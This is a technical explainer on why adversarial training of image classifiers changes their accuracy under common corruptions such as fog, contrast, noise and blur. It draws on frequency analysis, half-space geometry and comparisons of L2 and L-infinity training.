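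The ratios in the table add up to 16.24, and dividing by 15 gives 1.08, or a score of 108. The score would fall to 98 without brightness, and to 84 without brightness and fog. The overall result therefore depends on one or two corruptions that the ordinary network already handles well.

Average accuracy is easier to interpret, since it gives the share of images a network would label correctly if all the corruptions and severities were equally common. An mCE score also depends on the baseline. Very large ratios are less likely on ImageNet-C, where the usual baseline is the much weaker AlexNet. Some papers also use "mCE" for a plain average of error rates, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

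### The losses on fog, contrast and brightness

The adversarially trained network does worse than the ordinary one on brightened images mostly because its standard accuracy is lower. It labels 87.3% of clean images correctly and 87.1% of brightened ones, a drop of only 0.2 points. The ordinary network drops 1.3 points, from 96.3% to 94.9%. Fog, however, lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 14.6 points and the ordinary network's by 6.3.

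Adversarial training reduces accuracy on fog and contrast mostly at high severity. Ford and colleagues found that at the mildest setting of each corruption, the adversarially trained network was about eight points less accurate than an ordinary one, roughly the same gap as on clean images. At the most severe setting, it scored 44.2% on fog, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary network, and 55.3% on contrast, compared with 85.7%.

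The average loss on contrast is harder to determine because it depends on which networks are compared. The ordinary network that Ford and colleagues used averaged 92.2%, ten points more than the one in the table. The same adversarially trained network, at 77.0%, is therefore 15 points behind the first and 5 behind the second. Other networks trained at 8/255 score much lower. For example, the ResNet-18 of Sridhar and colleagues scored 42.5%, close to the result of Chan and colleagues. Differences in training, or in how the networks rescale their input, might explain the lower scores.

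A smaller radius reduces the losses but doesn't remove them. Kireev and colleagues got their best average at an L2 radius of 0.1. At that radius, accuracy on brightness fell from 93.3% to 92.0%, about as much as standard accuracy did, but accuracy fell from 88.5% to 77.5% on fog and from 76.4% to 63.5% on contrast. Even the smallest radius they tried, 0.01, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on fog and 4.1 on contrast. The drop in standard accuracy therefore cannot explain the losses on fog and contrast.

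In the same study, AdvProp kept 88.2% accuracy on fog but scored 68.6% on contrast. On Gaussian noise, it scored 77.0%, compared with 83.4% for plain L2 training.

### Images as sums of waves

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at spatial frequency, which is how quickly colour values change across a picture. A Fourier decomposition splits a picture into striped wave patterns. In one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, each wave contributes

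A cos( 2π(ux + vy)/32 − φ )

to the pixel in column x and row y. Here u and v are the numbers of full cycles across the width and height, A is the strength of the wave, and φ shifts its stripes sideways. If u and v are both zero, the wave is a uniform shade. With u = 1 and v = 0, it has one light band and one dark band. With u = 16 and v = 0, it alternates from one column of pixels to the next, which is as fast as a 32-pixel image allows. Adding all the waves together restores the picture exactly.

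Low-frequency waves carry gradual shading and large shapes, while high-frequency waves carry fine texture and sharp edges. Most of a natural photograph's energy (the sum of the squared wave strengths) is at low frequencies.

To find the frequencies of a corruption, Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version, decomposed the difference into waves of different frequencies, and averaged the strength of each wave over many images. The energy of random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while a photograph's is mostly at low ones, so noise is relatively high-frequency. Blur is also relatively high-frequency by this measure, because the difference consists largely of the fine detail that blurring removes.

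Fog and contrast changes have most of their energy at low frequencies. Fog adds a haze that varies slowly across the picture. Lowering the contrast moves every colour value towards the average, so subtracting the original picture from the result leaves a faint negative of the original, with the same mix of frequencies.

### The sensitivity map

The Fourier sensitivity map, or heat map, shows which frequencies a network is vulnerable to. Yin and colleagues made one for each network in four steps:

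1. They took a single wave and scaled it to a fixed L2 length, which was 4 for CIFAR-10, far above the usual attack radius of 0.5.
2. They added it to 1,000 test images, choosing at random whether to add or subtract it.
3. They measured the network's error rate on these images and coloured one point of the map accordingly.
4. They repeated this for every wave, placing the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map.

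The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer at high frequencies and somewhat more at the very lowest. A network that Yin and colleagues trained on images with random Gaussian noise had a similar map and similar strengths and weaknesses, scoring 92.3% on shot noise but only 71.9% on fog and 57.0% on contrast. The trade-off can therefore arise without adversarial training.

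According to Yin and colleagues, both kinds of training teach a network to ignore high-frequency information and rely more on low frequencies. Ordinary networks use high-frequency detail that people can hardly see. When they trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures with only high frequencies left, the networks labelled more than 50% correctly. This detail is so faint that a small perturbation can overwrite it, which probably makes it unreliable for a network under attack. A small perturbation has much less effect on the strong low-frequency content.

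The attacks are consistent with this. PGD perturbations against the ordinary network had energy at all frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. The errors that are still easiest to find in the adversarially trained network apparently involve coarse structure.

### Tests with filtered noise and filtered images

Yin and colleagues also filtered Gaussian noise to keep only its lowest or highest frequencies, scaled it to an L2 norm of 8 and added it to the test images. With only the lowest frequencies, up to one cycle across the image, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained network. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network was far more accurate. Since the total size of the noise was the same in both cases, its frequency must have caused the reversal.

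Filtering the images instead of the noise gives more direct evidence. Yin and colleagues trained a network without attacks but with a low-pass filter in front of it, which removes high frequencies from every image. Accuracy rose from the ordinary network's 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. The filter thus reproduces the general pattern, and its average accuracy of 83.0% is higher than that of adversarial training. But adversarial training helped much more with shot noise, reaching 82.8%, so it must do more than remove fine detail.

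Chan and colleagues tried to change a network's frequency preference during training. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where small changes affect the loss most, and added a term to the loss that favoured low frequencies in this gradient. Without adversarial training, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.3% on Gaussian noise, fell from 75.1% to 73.5% on contrast, and hardly changed on fog.

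They also reversed the term to favour high frequencies in a network trained on single-step attacks. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.2% on fog and from 44.1% to 50.9% on contrast, but fell from 69.4% to 62.9% on Gaussian noise. The frequency account predicts the direction of all three changes, but results varied by three to seven points between training runs, so this is only moderate support.

### The failure on fog

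If fog were difficult only because of its low-frequency content, training on noise with the same frequencies should help. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes each frequency in an image. They then generated random noise with the same average strength at every frequency and trained a network on images with this "fog noise" added.

The new network resisted low-frequency waves better than the ordinary one, as intended, but it was less accurate on CIFAR-10-C fog at every severity. Its accuracy was 90.9% on the mildest fog, compared with 96.1% for the ordinary network, and 46.3% on the most severe, compared with 74.3%.

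Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but can't ignore low ones, because they hold most of the content of natural images. Another possible reason is that a frequency profile describes fog incompletely. It records how strong each wave is, but not how the waves line up with each other or with the picture, and random noise doesn't reproduce either alignment.

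This result limits what the sensitivity map can predict. Resisting high-frequency waves seems to be a fairly good sign that a network will resist noise, but a network that resists low-frequency waves may not resist fog. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, found a similar gap when they added waves of all frequencies to the operations in AugMix. Average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% to 9.9%, and the network became much more resistant to waves across the whole map. But on CIFAR-100-C, the method did worse than plain AugMix on severe contrast changes and impulse noise.

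### Training that improves accuracy on fog

Other kinds of training do help with fog, so the losses are not an unavoidable result of handling noise better. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, 2021) took a network trained with AugMix on ImageNet-100 and trained it further on images with altered contrast. Accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness, and the error rate on clean images stayed at 11.8%. The network also improved on some types of noise but got worse on blur, which does not fit a simple division between high and low frequencies.

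As expected, smoothing the output of the network's first layer during training improved accuracy on high-frequency corruptions but lowered it on fog, contrast and brightness. It also raised the error rate on clean images to 14.8%. Averaging the predictions of two specialised networks, one for each end of the frequency range, largely avoided these losses in accuracy. The pair had an average error of 25.9% on corrupted images and 11.7% on clean ones. An ordinary pair, both trained on the same full set of noise, blur and contrast changes, had errors of 29.0% on corrupted images and 11.0% on clean ones.

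Yin and colleagues had already found a single network that did well on both noise and fog. They trained it with AutoAugment, a varied set of image operations that an automated search selected for high standard accuracy. They removed the brightness and contrast operations because the test includes those corruptions, although the remaining colour operations may overlap with the test a little. The network scored 94.6% on fog, 95.3% on contrast and 96.4% on brightness. Its average accuracy was 86.1% and its mCE was 64, both much better than with adversarial training.

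The adversarially trained network was still more accurate on five of the 15 corruptions: glass blur, shot noise, speckle noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. Its lead was largest on pixelation (85.3% against 70.7%). Pixelation was also the only corruption on which AutoAugment did worse than ordinary training.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still sort corruptions by frequency. *FastDINOv2* (2025), for example, groups brightness, contrast, fog and frost as low-frequency. Recent experiments on the frequency account have had mixed results, and none tested adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C.

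The link between low frequencies and fog has the strongest support. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks in which texture rather than shape identifies the class. Even mild fog lowered accuracy by up to 70%, because the networks had learned to use low-frequency cues that fog changes. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%.

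The link between low frequencies and resistance to noise looks weaker. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) penalized large weights, which made a network rely more on low frequencies. The network was more robust to reduced resolution but lost accuracy faster than the baseline under Gaussian noise, probably because the noise also disturbs low frequencies and the network had less other information to use. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), steering a ResNet-18 towards low frequencies raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by only 0.3 points and lowered its standard accuracy by 0.6 points.

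Reliance on low frequencies may also be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to match activity in the human visual system, which makes them harder to attack. The more robust networks relied more on low frequencies (rank correlation 0.87). But when Shao and colleagues produced a much stronger low-frequency preference by scrambling the other frequencies in some training images, resistance to attack improved only modestly. If the same is true of adversarial training, the frequency preference might explain the losses on fog but little of the protection against attacks.

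### Loss of contrast as another explanation

Fog and contrast changes also both make the differences within a picture fainter. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer whenever colour values change by less than the radius, so it may also teach the network to ignore faint differences that are real. Suppose an object differs from its background by 40 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If contrast falls to a fifth of its original level, the difference shrinks to 8 steps, which is as large as the changes the network learned to ignore at the usual L-infinity radius.

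*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) gives some indirect support. Undefended networks trained on images with half the contrast were about 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate under attacks of radius 2/255 than networks trained on the higher-contrast images, although their accuracy without an attack was about the same. An attack of a given size evidently does more damage when the image has less contrast. But the experiment did not test adversarially trained networks on fog.

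This explanation fits several results that are hard to explain by frequency. Brightening is also a low-frequency change, but it leaves most differences between pixels intact, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on brightened images only slightly more than on clean ones. Training on images with altered contrast helps with fog because the network has to use faint differences, which training on fog noise does not require.

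Loss of contrast cannot be the whole explanation either. In the filtered-noise test, slow waves made the adversarially trained network less accurate than the ordinary one even at full contrast. Slow waves and loss of contrast may therefore both contribute to the drop in accuracy on fog, and the experiments so far do not separate their effects.

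## Why does training against tiny worst-case changes help with large random ones?

Random noise changes an image a lot, but only a small part of the change points towards the classifier's nearest error. Moving that error slightly further away can therefore prevent many mistakes on noisy images. This explanation fits measurements for Gaussian noise fairly well, but it does not explain why adversarial training helps with blur or harms accuracy on fog and low contrast.

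### How far corruptions move an image

Kireev and colleagues got their best corruption accuracy with an L2 training radius of 0.1. They also measured the average L2 distance between clean CIFAR-10 images and their corrupted versions, which ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightening. The mean over all 75 corruption variants is 5.1, about fifty times the training radius.

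Adversarial training with a radius of only 0.01 raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 59.6%, although even the mildest level of that noise moves an image by 2.2, more than 200 times as far. Resistance to attack, by contrast, extends little beyond the radius used in training, according to Kireev and colleagues.

### The half-space model

Ford and colleagues explain the difference with a simple geometric model. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image x, so that all the errors lie in a half-space, the region on the far side of a plane. Let d be the distance from x to the plane, and let w be the unit vector pointing along the shortest path to it. A perturbation δ causes an error only if its component in that direction, w·δ, is at least d. The rest of the perturbation moves the image parallel to the plane, which doesn't bring it any closer to an error.

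Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, with standard deviation σ, to each colour value. The component w·δ is then also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many colour values the image has. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the error rate in noise is

μ = P(w·δ ≥ d) = 1 − Φ(d/σ) = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

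The minus sign makes d positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a 1% error rate in noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, its nearest error is at distance 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, where n is the number of colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which gives a length of 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. With only three colour values, the typical length would be 0.17, and most noisy images would be closer than the nearest error.

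The formula also shows why training with a radius of 0.1 can help against much larger noise. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of 5.54, but it typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the plane, and only this part of the movement affects whether the image crosses. It is about as large as the training radius. If training moves the plane from 0.1 to 0.2 away, the share of noisy images that cross it falls from 16% to 2.3%.

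### Tests of the model on real networks

A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, so a model that assumes a flat one needs testing. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already proved a related result in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the boundary curves only slightly, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial one to cause an error, where n is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that factor is about 55.

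They also considered an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation, but only from combinations of m random directions. The predicted length is then √(n/m) times the minimum. They tested this on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, none of them adversarially trained, with m as low as 1% of n. The measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction, which suggests that these networks' boundaries are nearly flat close to the test images.

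Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula more directly. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which a network's error rate was 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error and measured its distance d from the clean image. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most images fell close to the predicted line, d = 2.33σ.

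The adversarially trained network departed from the line most, with errors further away than its performance in noise predicted. Adversarial training and noise training both increased the distance to the nearest error and the tolerable noise level, but adversarial training increased the distance more and noise training increased the noise level more. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

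The prediction can be much less accurate for a single picture. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD searched for any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024.

Increasing the radius also helps only up to a point. In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, accuracy on Gaussian noise peaked at 85.1% with an L2 radius of 0.2 and fell to 78.4% with a radius of 1. If training at 0.5 moved the boundary 0.5 away from every test image, noise of σ = 0.1 would cause an error about three times in ten million. But the network trained at 0.5 mislabelled 16.2% of the noisy images. Training evidently didn't achieve that distance for many test images, including some that the network mislabels even without noise.

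### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Add Gaussian noise to an image many times, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

with equality when the errors form a half-space. This follows from a more general form of the theorem, which holds for every distance r ≥ 0:

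P(a noisy copy is within r of an error) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

If r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), the right-hand side is Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance r of an error. Among all sets of errors that contain 1% of the noisy copies, a half-space has the fewest other copies close to it.

A classifier with 1% errors at σ = 0.1 therefore has an error within 0.23 of at least half of its noisy images, whatever its design. To keep half of them at least 0.5 from any error, it would need an error rate below three in ten million. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. All five networks they tested were close to the limit, so they could hardly become more resistant to attacks on noisy images without making fewer errors on those images.

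The theorem bounds the distance from noisy images to the nearest error, using the same expression as the half-space model. An ordinary attack starts from a clean image, which is typically 5.54 away from its noisy copies at σ = 0.1. We can't conclude anything about the clean image's distance to the nearest error without an assumption about the boundary.

Robustness to small worst-case changes doesn't guarantee robustness to large random ones, or the reverse. A classifier that labeled everything within distance 5 of a clean image correctly and everything further away incorrectly would resist every attack of radius 0.5. But it would misclassify almost every noisy copy at σ = 0.1, because the lengths of the noise cluster tightly around 5.54. If a classifier were instead wrong only inside a tiny ball at distance 0.1 from the clean image, an attacker could reach the ball easily, but random noise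 almost never would.

Resistance to attack at clean images is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for resistance to noise. Ford and colleagues write that the inequality means resistance to attack implies resistance to noise, but this is true only for attacks on noisy images. For clean images, the connection depends on the decision boundary being roughly flat between the image and its noisy versions. Their measurements support this for several networks but can't guarantee it for others.

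Robustness to random noise can guarantee some robustness to worst-case changes if the classifier also adds noise to images when it classifies them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) derives a radius within which no attack can change the label of such a classifier. The radius grows with the gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely labels under noise. The guarantee does not apply to a network that only trains on noise.

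### The MNIST exception

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues gained resistance to attack without gaining resistance to noise. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Gaussian noise limited to the data's 100 main directions of variation | 63.3% | 47.1% |
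| Pepper noise on 20% of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely cause is that the network rounds pixels to black or white, as mentioned earlier. If it rounds at the midpoint, an attacker who can change every pixel by less than half the brightness range cannot affect the result. Gaussian noise has no such limit. With σ = 0.3, it pushes about 5% of black pixels past the midpoint, and rounding turns them fully white. Pepper noise is worse still, because it changes the affected pixels completely.

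Rounding makes the boundary very far from flat. The network's output is constant within a box around each digit and can change abruptly outside it, much like that of the first of the two imaginary classifiers. A network has less opportunity to round the colour values in photographs because they are spread over the whole range.

### Noise as a check on defences

A defence can seem to resist attack because it hides the gradients that the attack follows. Random noise is generated without gradients, so hiding them does not protect against it. If a defence has moved the decision boundary farther from the images, and the boundary is roughly flat, accuracy on noisy images should also improve.

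Ford and colleagues measured accuracy in Gaussian noise for a group of published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already defeated. The defences included JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, removing noise with a second network, and randomly resizing the image. None of them improved accuracy, whereas training on noisy images did. This test could have revealed the problem with much less effort than a good attack.

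The test can also mislead, because it would have rejected the MNIST network, whose resistance to small L-infinity changes is real, and would pass a network merely trained on noisy images. Good accuracy in noise is also weak evidence that no errors lie nearby. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found that a gradient-based attack could change the label of about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. With perturbations up to twice as long as the successful attack, only 0.17% of these images were misclassified even once. With perturbations up to five times as long, 2.6% were.

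Sutton and colleagues proved why such errors are hard to find at random. If the boundary is a plane at distance d, a perturbation drawn evenly from a ball of radius R crosses it with a probability of at most

½ (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the plane, this limit is about one in ten million per perturbation. Yet Sutton and colleagues found errors on 41% of the vulnerable images using perturbations up to ten times as long as the attack, far more than a flat boundary at the measured distance allows. The attack may have overestimated the distance. If the nearest errors were half as far away, the limit would rise to about 1% per perturbation, high enough for 2,000 tries to find errors. Curved boundaries could also explain the result.

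### Training on noise instead

If resistance to noise is the aim, training on noisy images seems more direct than adversarial training. This method, Gaussian augmentation, minimises the average loss over random perturbations. Since the noise has a length close to σ√n, the average is effectively taken over the surface of a sphere:

- Gaussian augmentation: minimise the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖₂ ≈ σ√n
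- L2 adversarial training: minimise the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

If the maximum loss over a ball around the clean image is low, the loss is low everywhere in the ball, including at the clean image itself. A low average loss on the sphere does not guarantee a low loss inside it, where the clean image and its mildly corrupted versions lie.

Kireev and colleagues observed the consequence on CIFAR-10 when they trained a network only on images with noise of σ = 0.05 and measured its loss at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network had specialised in one amount of noise, which they call σ-overfitting. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) independently reported the same problem. As networks grew larger, their error on the noisy training images fell slowly, but their error on clean images and at other noise levels increased.

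A simple remedy is to add noise to only half of the images in each training batch. The table gives results for the ResNet-18 networks of Kireev and colleagues, each with its best noise level or radius. The noise column averages Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and the next column averages the other 12 corruptions.

| Training | Clean images | Three kinds of noise | Other 12 corruptions | All 15 |
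|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Noise on all images | 92.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 89.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| L2 adversarial | 93.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |

Training with noise on half the images beats adversarial training on average, but the lead comes entirely from the noise corruptions, one of which the network saw during training. The two methods are practically equal on the other 12 corruptions. A network trained with noise on all images does slightly worse on those 12 than an ordinary network.

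L2 adversarial training did not overfit to one noise level, and mixing in clean images made little difference. Kireev and colleagues suggest that this is because the perturbations are so small. The noise that worked best had a length of 2.77 when added to all images and 5.54 when added to half, while the best adversarial perturbations had a length of only 0.1. A network trained on images so close to the clean ones is less likely to lose accuracy on clean images.

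The difference between the two noise schemes was larger on ImageNet-100. Adding noise to all images lowered corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%, even at the smallest noise level tried. Adding noise to half the images raised it to 55.2%, compared with 48.4% for L2 adversarial training, but lowered standard accuracy by 2.8 points. Some of the overfitting remained, as the loss was about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45.

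These details may explain why earlier studies disagreed about noise training. Ford and colleagues drew a new noise level for each image, from zero up to a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 0.1, the network scored 81.2% on their version of the CIFAR-10-C average, about the same as the adversarially trained one. With a maximum of 0.4, it scored 74.7%, below the ordinary network's 76.3%. Rusak and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet, kept half of each batch clean, and found that intermediate noise levels worked best. Too much noise led to overfitting, and too little left the images almost unchanged.

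Noise training is also an inefficient way to move the nearest errors farther from an image. At σ = 0.1, about one in 740 noisy copies reaches an error 0.3 away, and about one in three million reaches an error 0.5 away. Adversarial training searches for these errors directly. Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improved resistance to attack, but less than adversarial training did. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, training with even large random perturbations did not significantly reduce vulnerability to attack, and it lowered accuracy considerably.

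### Gradient regularisation as a rival explanation

Adversarial training might help simply because it makes the loss less steep around each image. For a very small radius,

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε ‖∇L(θ, x, y)‖₂

where the gradient ∇L is taken with respect to the image. The second term penalises a steep loss. Gaussian augmentation also reduces to a penalty on the gradient when the noise is small enough. If this were the whole explanation, adding the penalty to ordinary training should work just as well. Researchers call that method gradient regularisation.

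Kireev and colleagues tried it with a tuned penalty. Corruption accuracy rose to 78.3%, a gain less than half as large as that from L2 adversarial training. Nearly all the increase was on noise, where average accuracy over the three types rose from 52.9% to 69.6%. Average accuracy on the other 12 corruptions rose only from 80.1% to 80.5%.

A less steep loss at the clean image may therefore explain part of the improvement on noise, but very little elsewhere. The penalty controls the slope only at the image itself, so unlike adversarial training at a radius of 0.1, it cannot detect a loss that curves upwards a short distance away.

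### Corruptions that the noise argument leaves unexplained

Ford and colleagues derived their argument for noise that is equally strong in all directions and left the more complicated relationship with other corruptions to future work. Blur, JPEG compression and fog are not this kind of noise, because the changes they make depend on the picture or have a definite structure.

The length of a corruption is a poor guide to its effect, so the argument about random noise may not extend to corruptions. It would extend if a corruption had no particular relation to the boundary. A change of length 5 would then move a CIFAR-10 image only about 5/√3072, or 0.09, towards the nearest error, as noise of that length would. However, fog and brightening move an image by similar average distances, 6.8 and 7.1, yet L2 adversarial training reduces accuracy much more on fog. For elastic distortion, the average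 distance even falls from 7.4 to 4.8 as the severity increases.

The direction of the change must matter too. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the theory to Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which records its strength in each direction, scaled so that the total variance is 1. The noise needed to cause an error is then longer than the shortest adversarial perturbation by a factor of roughly

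‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂

For noise that is equally strong in all directions, this factor is √n, or 55 for CIFAR-10. If the noise is confined to 1% of the directions and w lies among them, the factor drops to 5.5, so structured noise of the same length can be ten times as damaging. Noise confined to directions at right angles to w causes no errors.

This broadly fits the frequency account of fog. If adversarial training makes a network rely more on coarse structure, w should contain more low frequencies, and a low-frequency corruption will then move images further towards an error. But training on random noise with the same frequencies as fog was a poor substitute for training on fog itself, so a covariance matrix probably doesn't capture everything that matters.

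The best training radius also varies by corruption, so no single distance to the boundary accounts for the results. In the L2 experiments of Kireev and colleagues, the best radius was 0.5 for impulse noise, 0.2 for Gaussian noise, 0.05 for frost, and zero (ordinary training) for fog and contrast.

Adversarial training helps with blur, even though blur adds no random noise. Ford and colleagues found that it worked better than noise training on every type of blur. But when Kireev and colleagues added noise to only half the training images, their network averaged 83.3% accuracy on the four blurs in the usual benchmark, against 83.2% for L2 adversarial training. Noise training may therefore have done worse in the earlier study because it used too few clean images. Both methods still beat the ordinary network's 74.8%, and the half-space model doesn't explain why.

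*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) models images as containing robust features, and non-robust ones that small perturbations can reverse. It proves that standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. This could help explain the gains on blur if blurring mostly damages non-robust features, but the theorems are about attacks and do not show that it does.

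## Why do L2-trained models do better than L-infinity-trained ones?

Published L2-trained classifiers are about five to nine points more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than comparable L-infinity-trained ones, mostly because the L2 benchmark uses a much smaller radius. When models are trained at the best radius for each norm, the L2 lead shrinks to 0.7 points. That remaining lead may come largely from noise corruptions, especially those that change a few pixels a lot.

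### The gap between published models

When Croce and colleagues compared the models in their 2021 collection on CIFAR-10-C, the robust models tended to beat the ordinary network, and the L2 models did so most clearly. The models come from many papers, so the fairest comparison is between two networks from the same group, one trained for each norm. The 2021 corruption leaderboard has three such pairs. All six networks use the same very large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, and were trained with the usual radii of 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity.

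| Training recipe | L2, standard accuracy | L2, corruption accuracy | L-infinity, standard accuracy | L-infinity, corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, extra data | 95.7% | 88.2% | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| 2020, extra data | 94.7% | 87.7% | 91.1% | 81.8% |
| 2020, no extra data | 90.9% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The L2 networks lead by 5.4, 5.8 and 8.5 points on corrupted images. On clean images they already lead by 3.5, 3.6 and 5.6 points, so about two thirds of each gap exists before any corruption. (The corruption leaderboard gives the first L2 network a standard accuracy of 92.2%, the same as its L-infinity counterpart. The L2 leaderboard gives 95.7%, which is almost certainly the correct figure.)

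### The difference in radius

The gap on clean images probably comes from the size of the perturbations. As calculated earlier, changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 benchmark's radius of 0.5.

Training on larger perturbations usually lowers standard accuracy more, and the 2021 leaderboards fit this. In all twelve pairs of networks that share a paper, an architecture and the same use of extra data but differ in training norm, the L2 network has higher standard accuracy, by 3.2 to 6.8 points. The L-infinity task also seems harder at these radii, since the best robust accuracy in 2021 was 66.6% for L-infinity and 82.3% for L2.

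Differences in standard accuracy carry over to corrupted images even among models trained with the same norm. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models under many shifts. Among the CIFAR-10 models trained for L-infinity robustness, a linear fit on standard accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation in average corruption accuracy (R² = 0.98). The fit was much looser for contrast (R² = 0.70) and impulse noise (R² = 0.44), and for noise, fog and contrast it weakened further when they left out the poorer models.

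However, standard accuracy does not explain the whole gap. In the table, the L2 network without extra data and the 2020 L-infinity network with extra data have nearly the same accuracy on clean images, at 90.9% and 91.1%. The L2 network is still three points more accurate on corrupted images, although it had less training data.

Those three points could come from the norm or from the radius, because a large radius also directly lowers accuracy on some corruptions. When Kireev and colleagues raised the L2 radius from 0.1 to 1, accuracy fell by 23 points on fog and 20 on contrast, but by only 13 on brightness, where accuracy usually stays close to standard accuracy. Separating the two causes requires varying the radius within each norm.

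### The comparison at the best radii

Kireev and colleagues did this with the same architecture and training settings for both norms. Their results at the benchmark radii reproduce the gap between the published models, and their results at the best radii show how much of it is due to the norm:

| Network and dataset | Radii | L2 | L-infinity | L2 lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | benchmark (0.5 and 8/255) | 79.4% | 73.8% | 5.6 |
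| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | best (0.1 and 1/255) | 83.4% | 82.7% | 0.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10-C | best | 85.5% | 84.8% | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | best | 48.4% | 47.7% | 0.7 |

On the ResNet-18, tuning removes about seven eighths of the L2 lead. Standard accuracy is also nearly equal at the best radii.

The remaining 0.7 points are probably not just chance. A related method varied by only 0.2 points between training runs, and the lead is the same in all three settings. Part of the lead on CIFAR-10 may come from a coarser search over L-infinity radii. Kireev and colleagues tried five L2 radii between 0.05 and 0.2, but the L-infinity radii they tried around the best one differed by a factor of two, so they may have missed a slightly better L-infinity radius. This can't explain the lead on ImageNet-100, where they tried eight L-infinity radii and only four L2 radii.

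The lead also depends on the rest of the training. On CIFAR-10-C, it was 0.5 points when the models were also trained with AugMix, and it disappeared when AugMix included its consistency loss.

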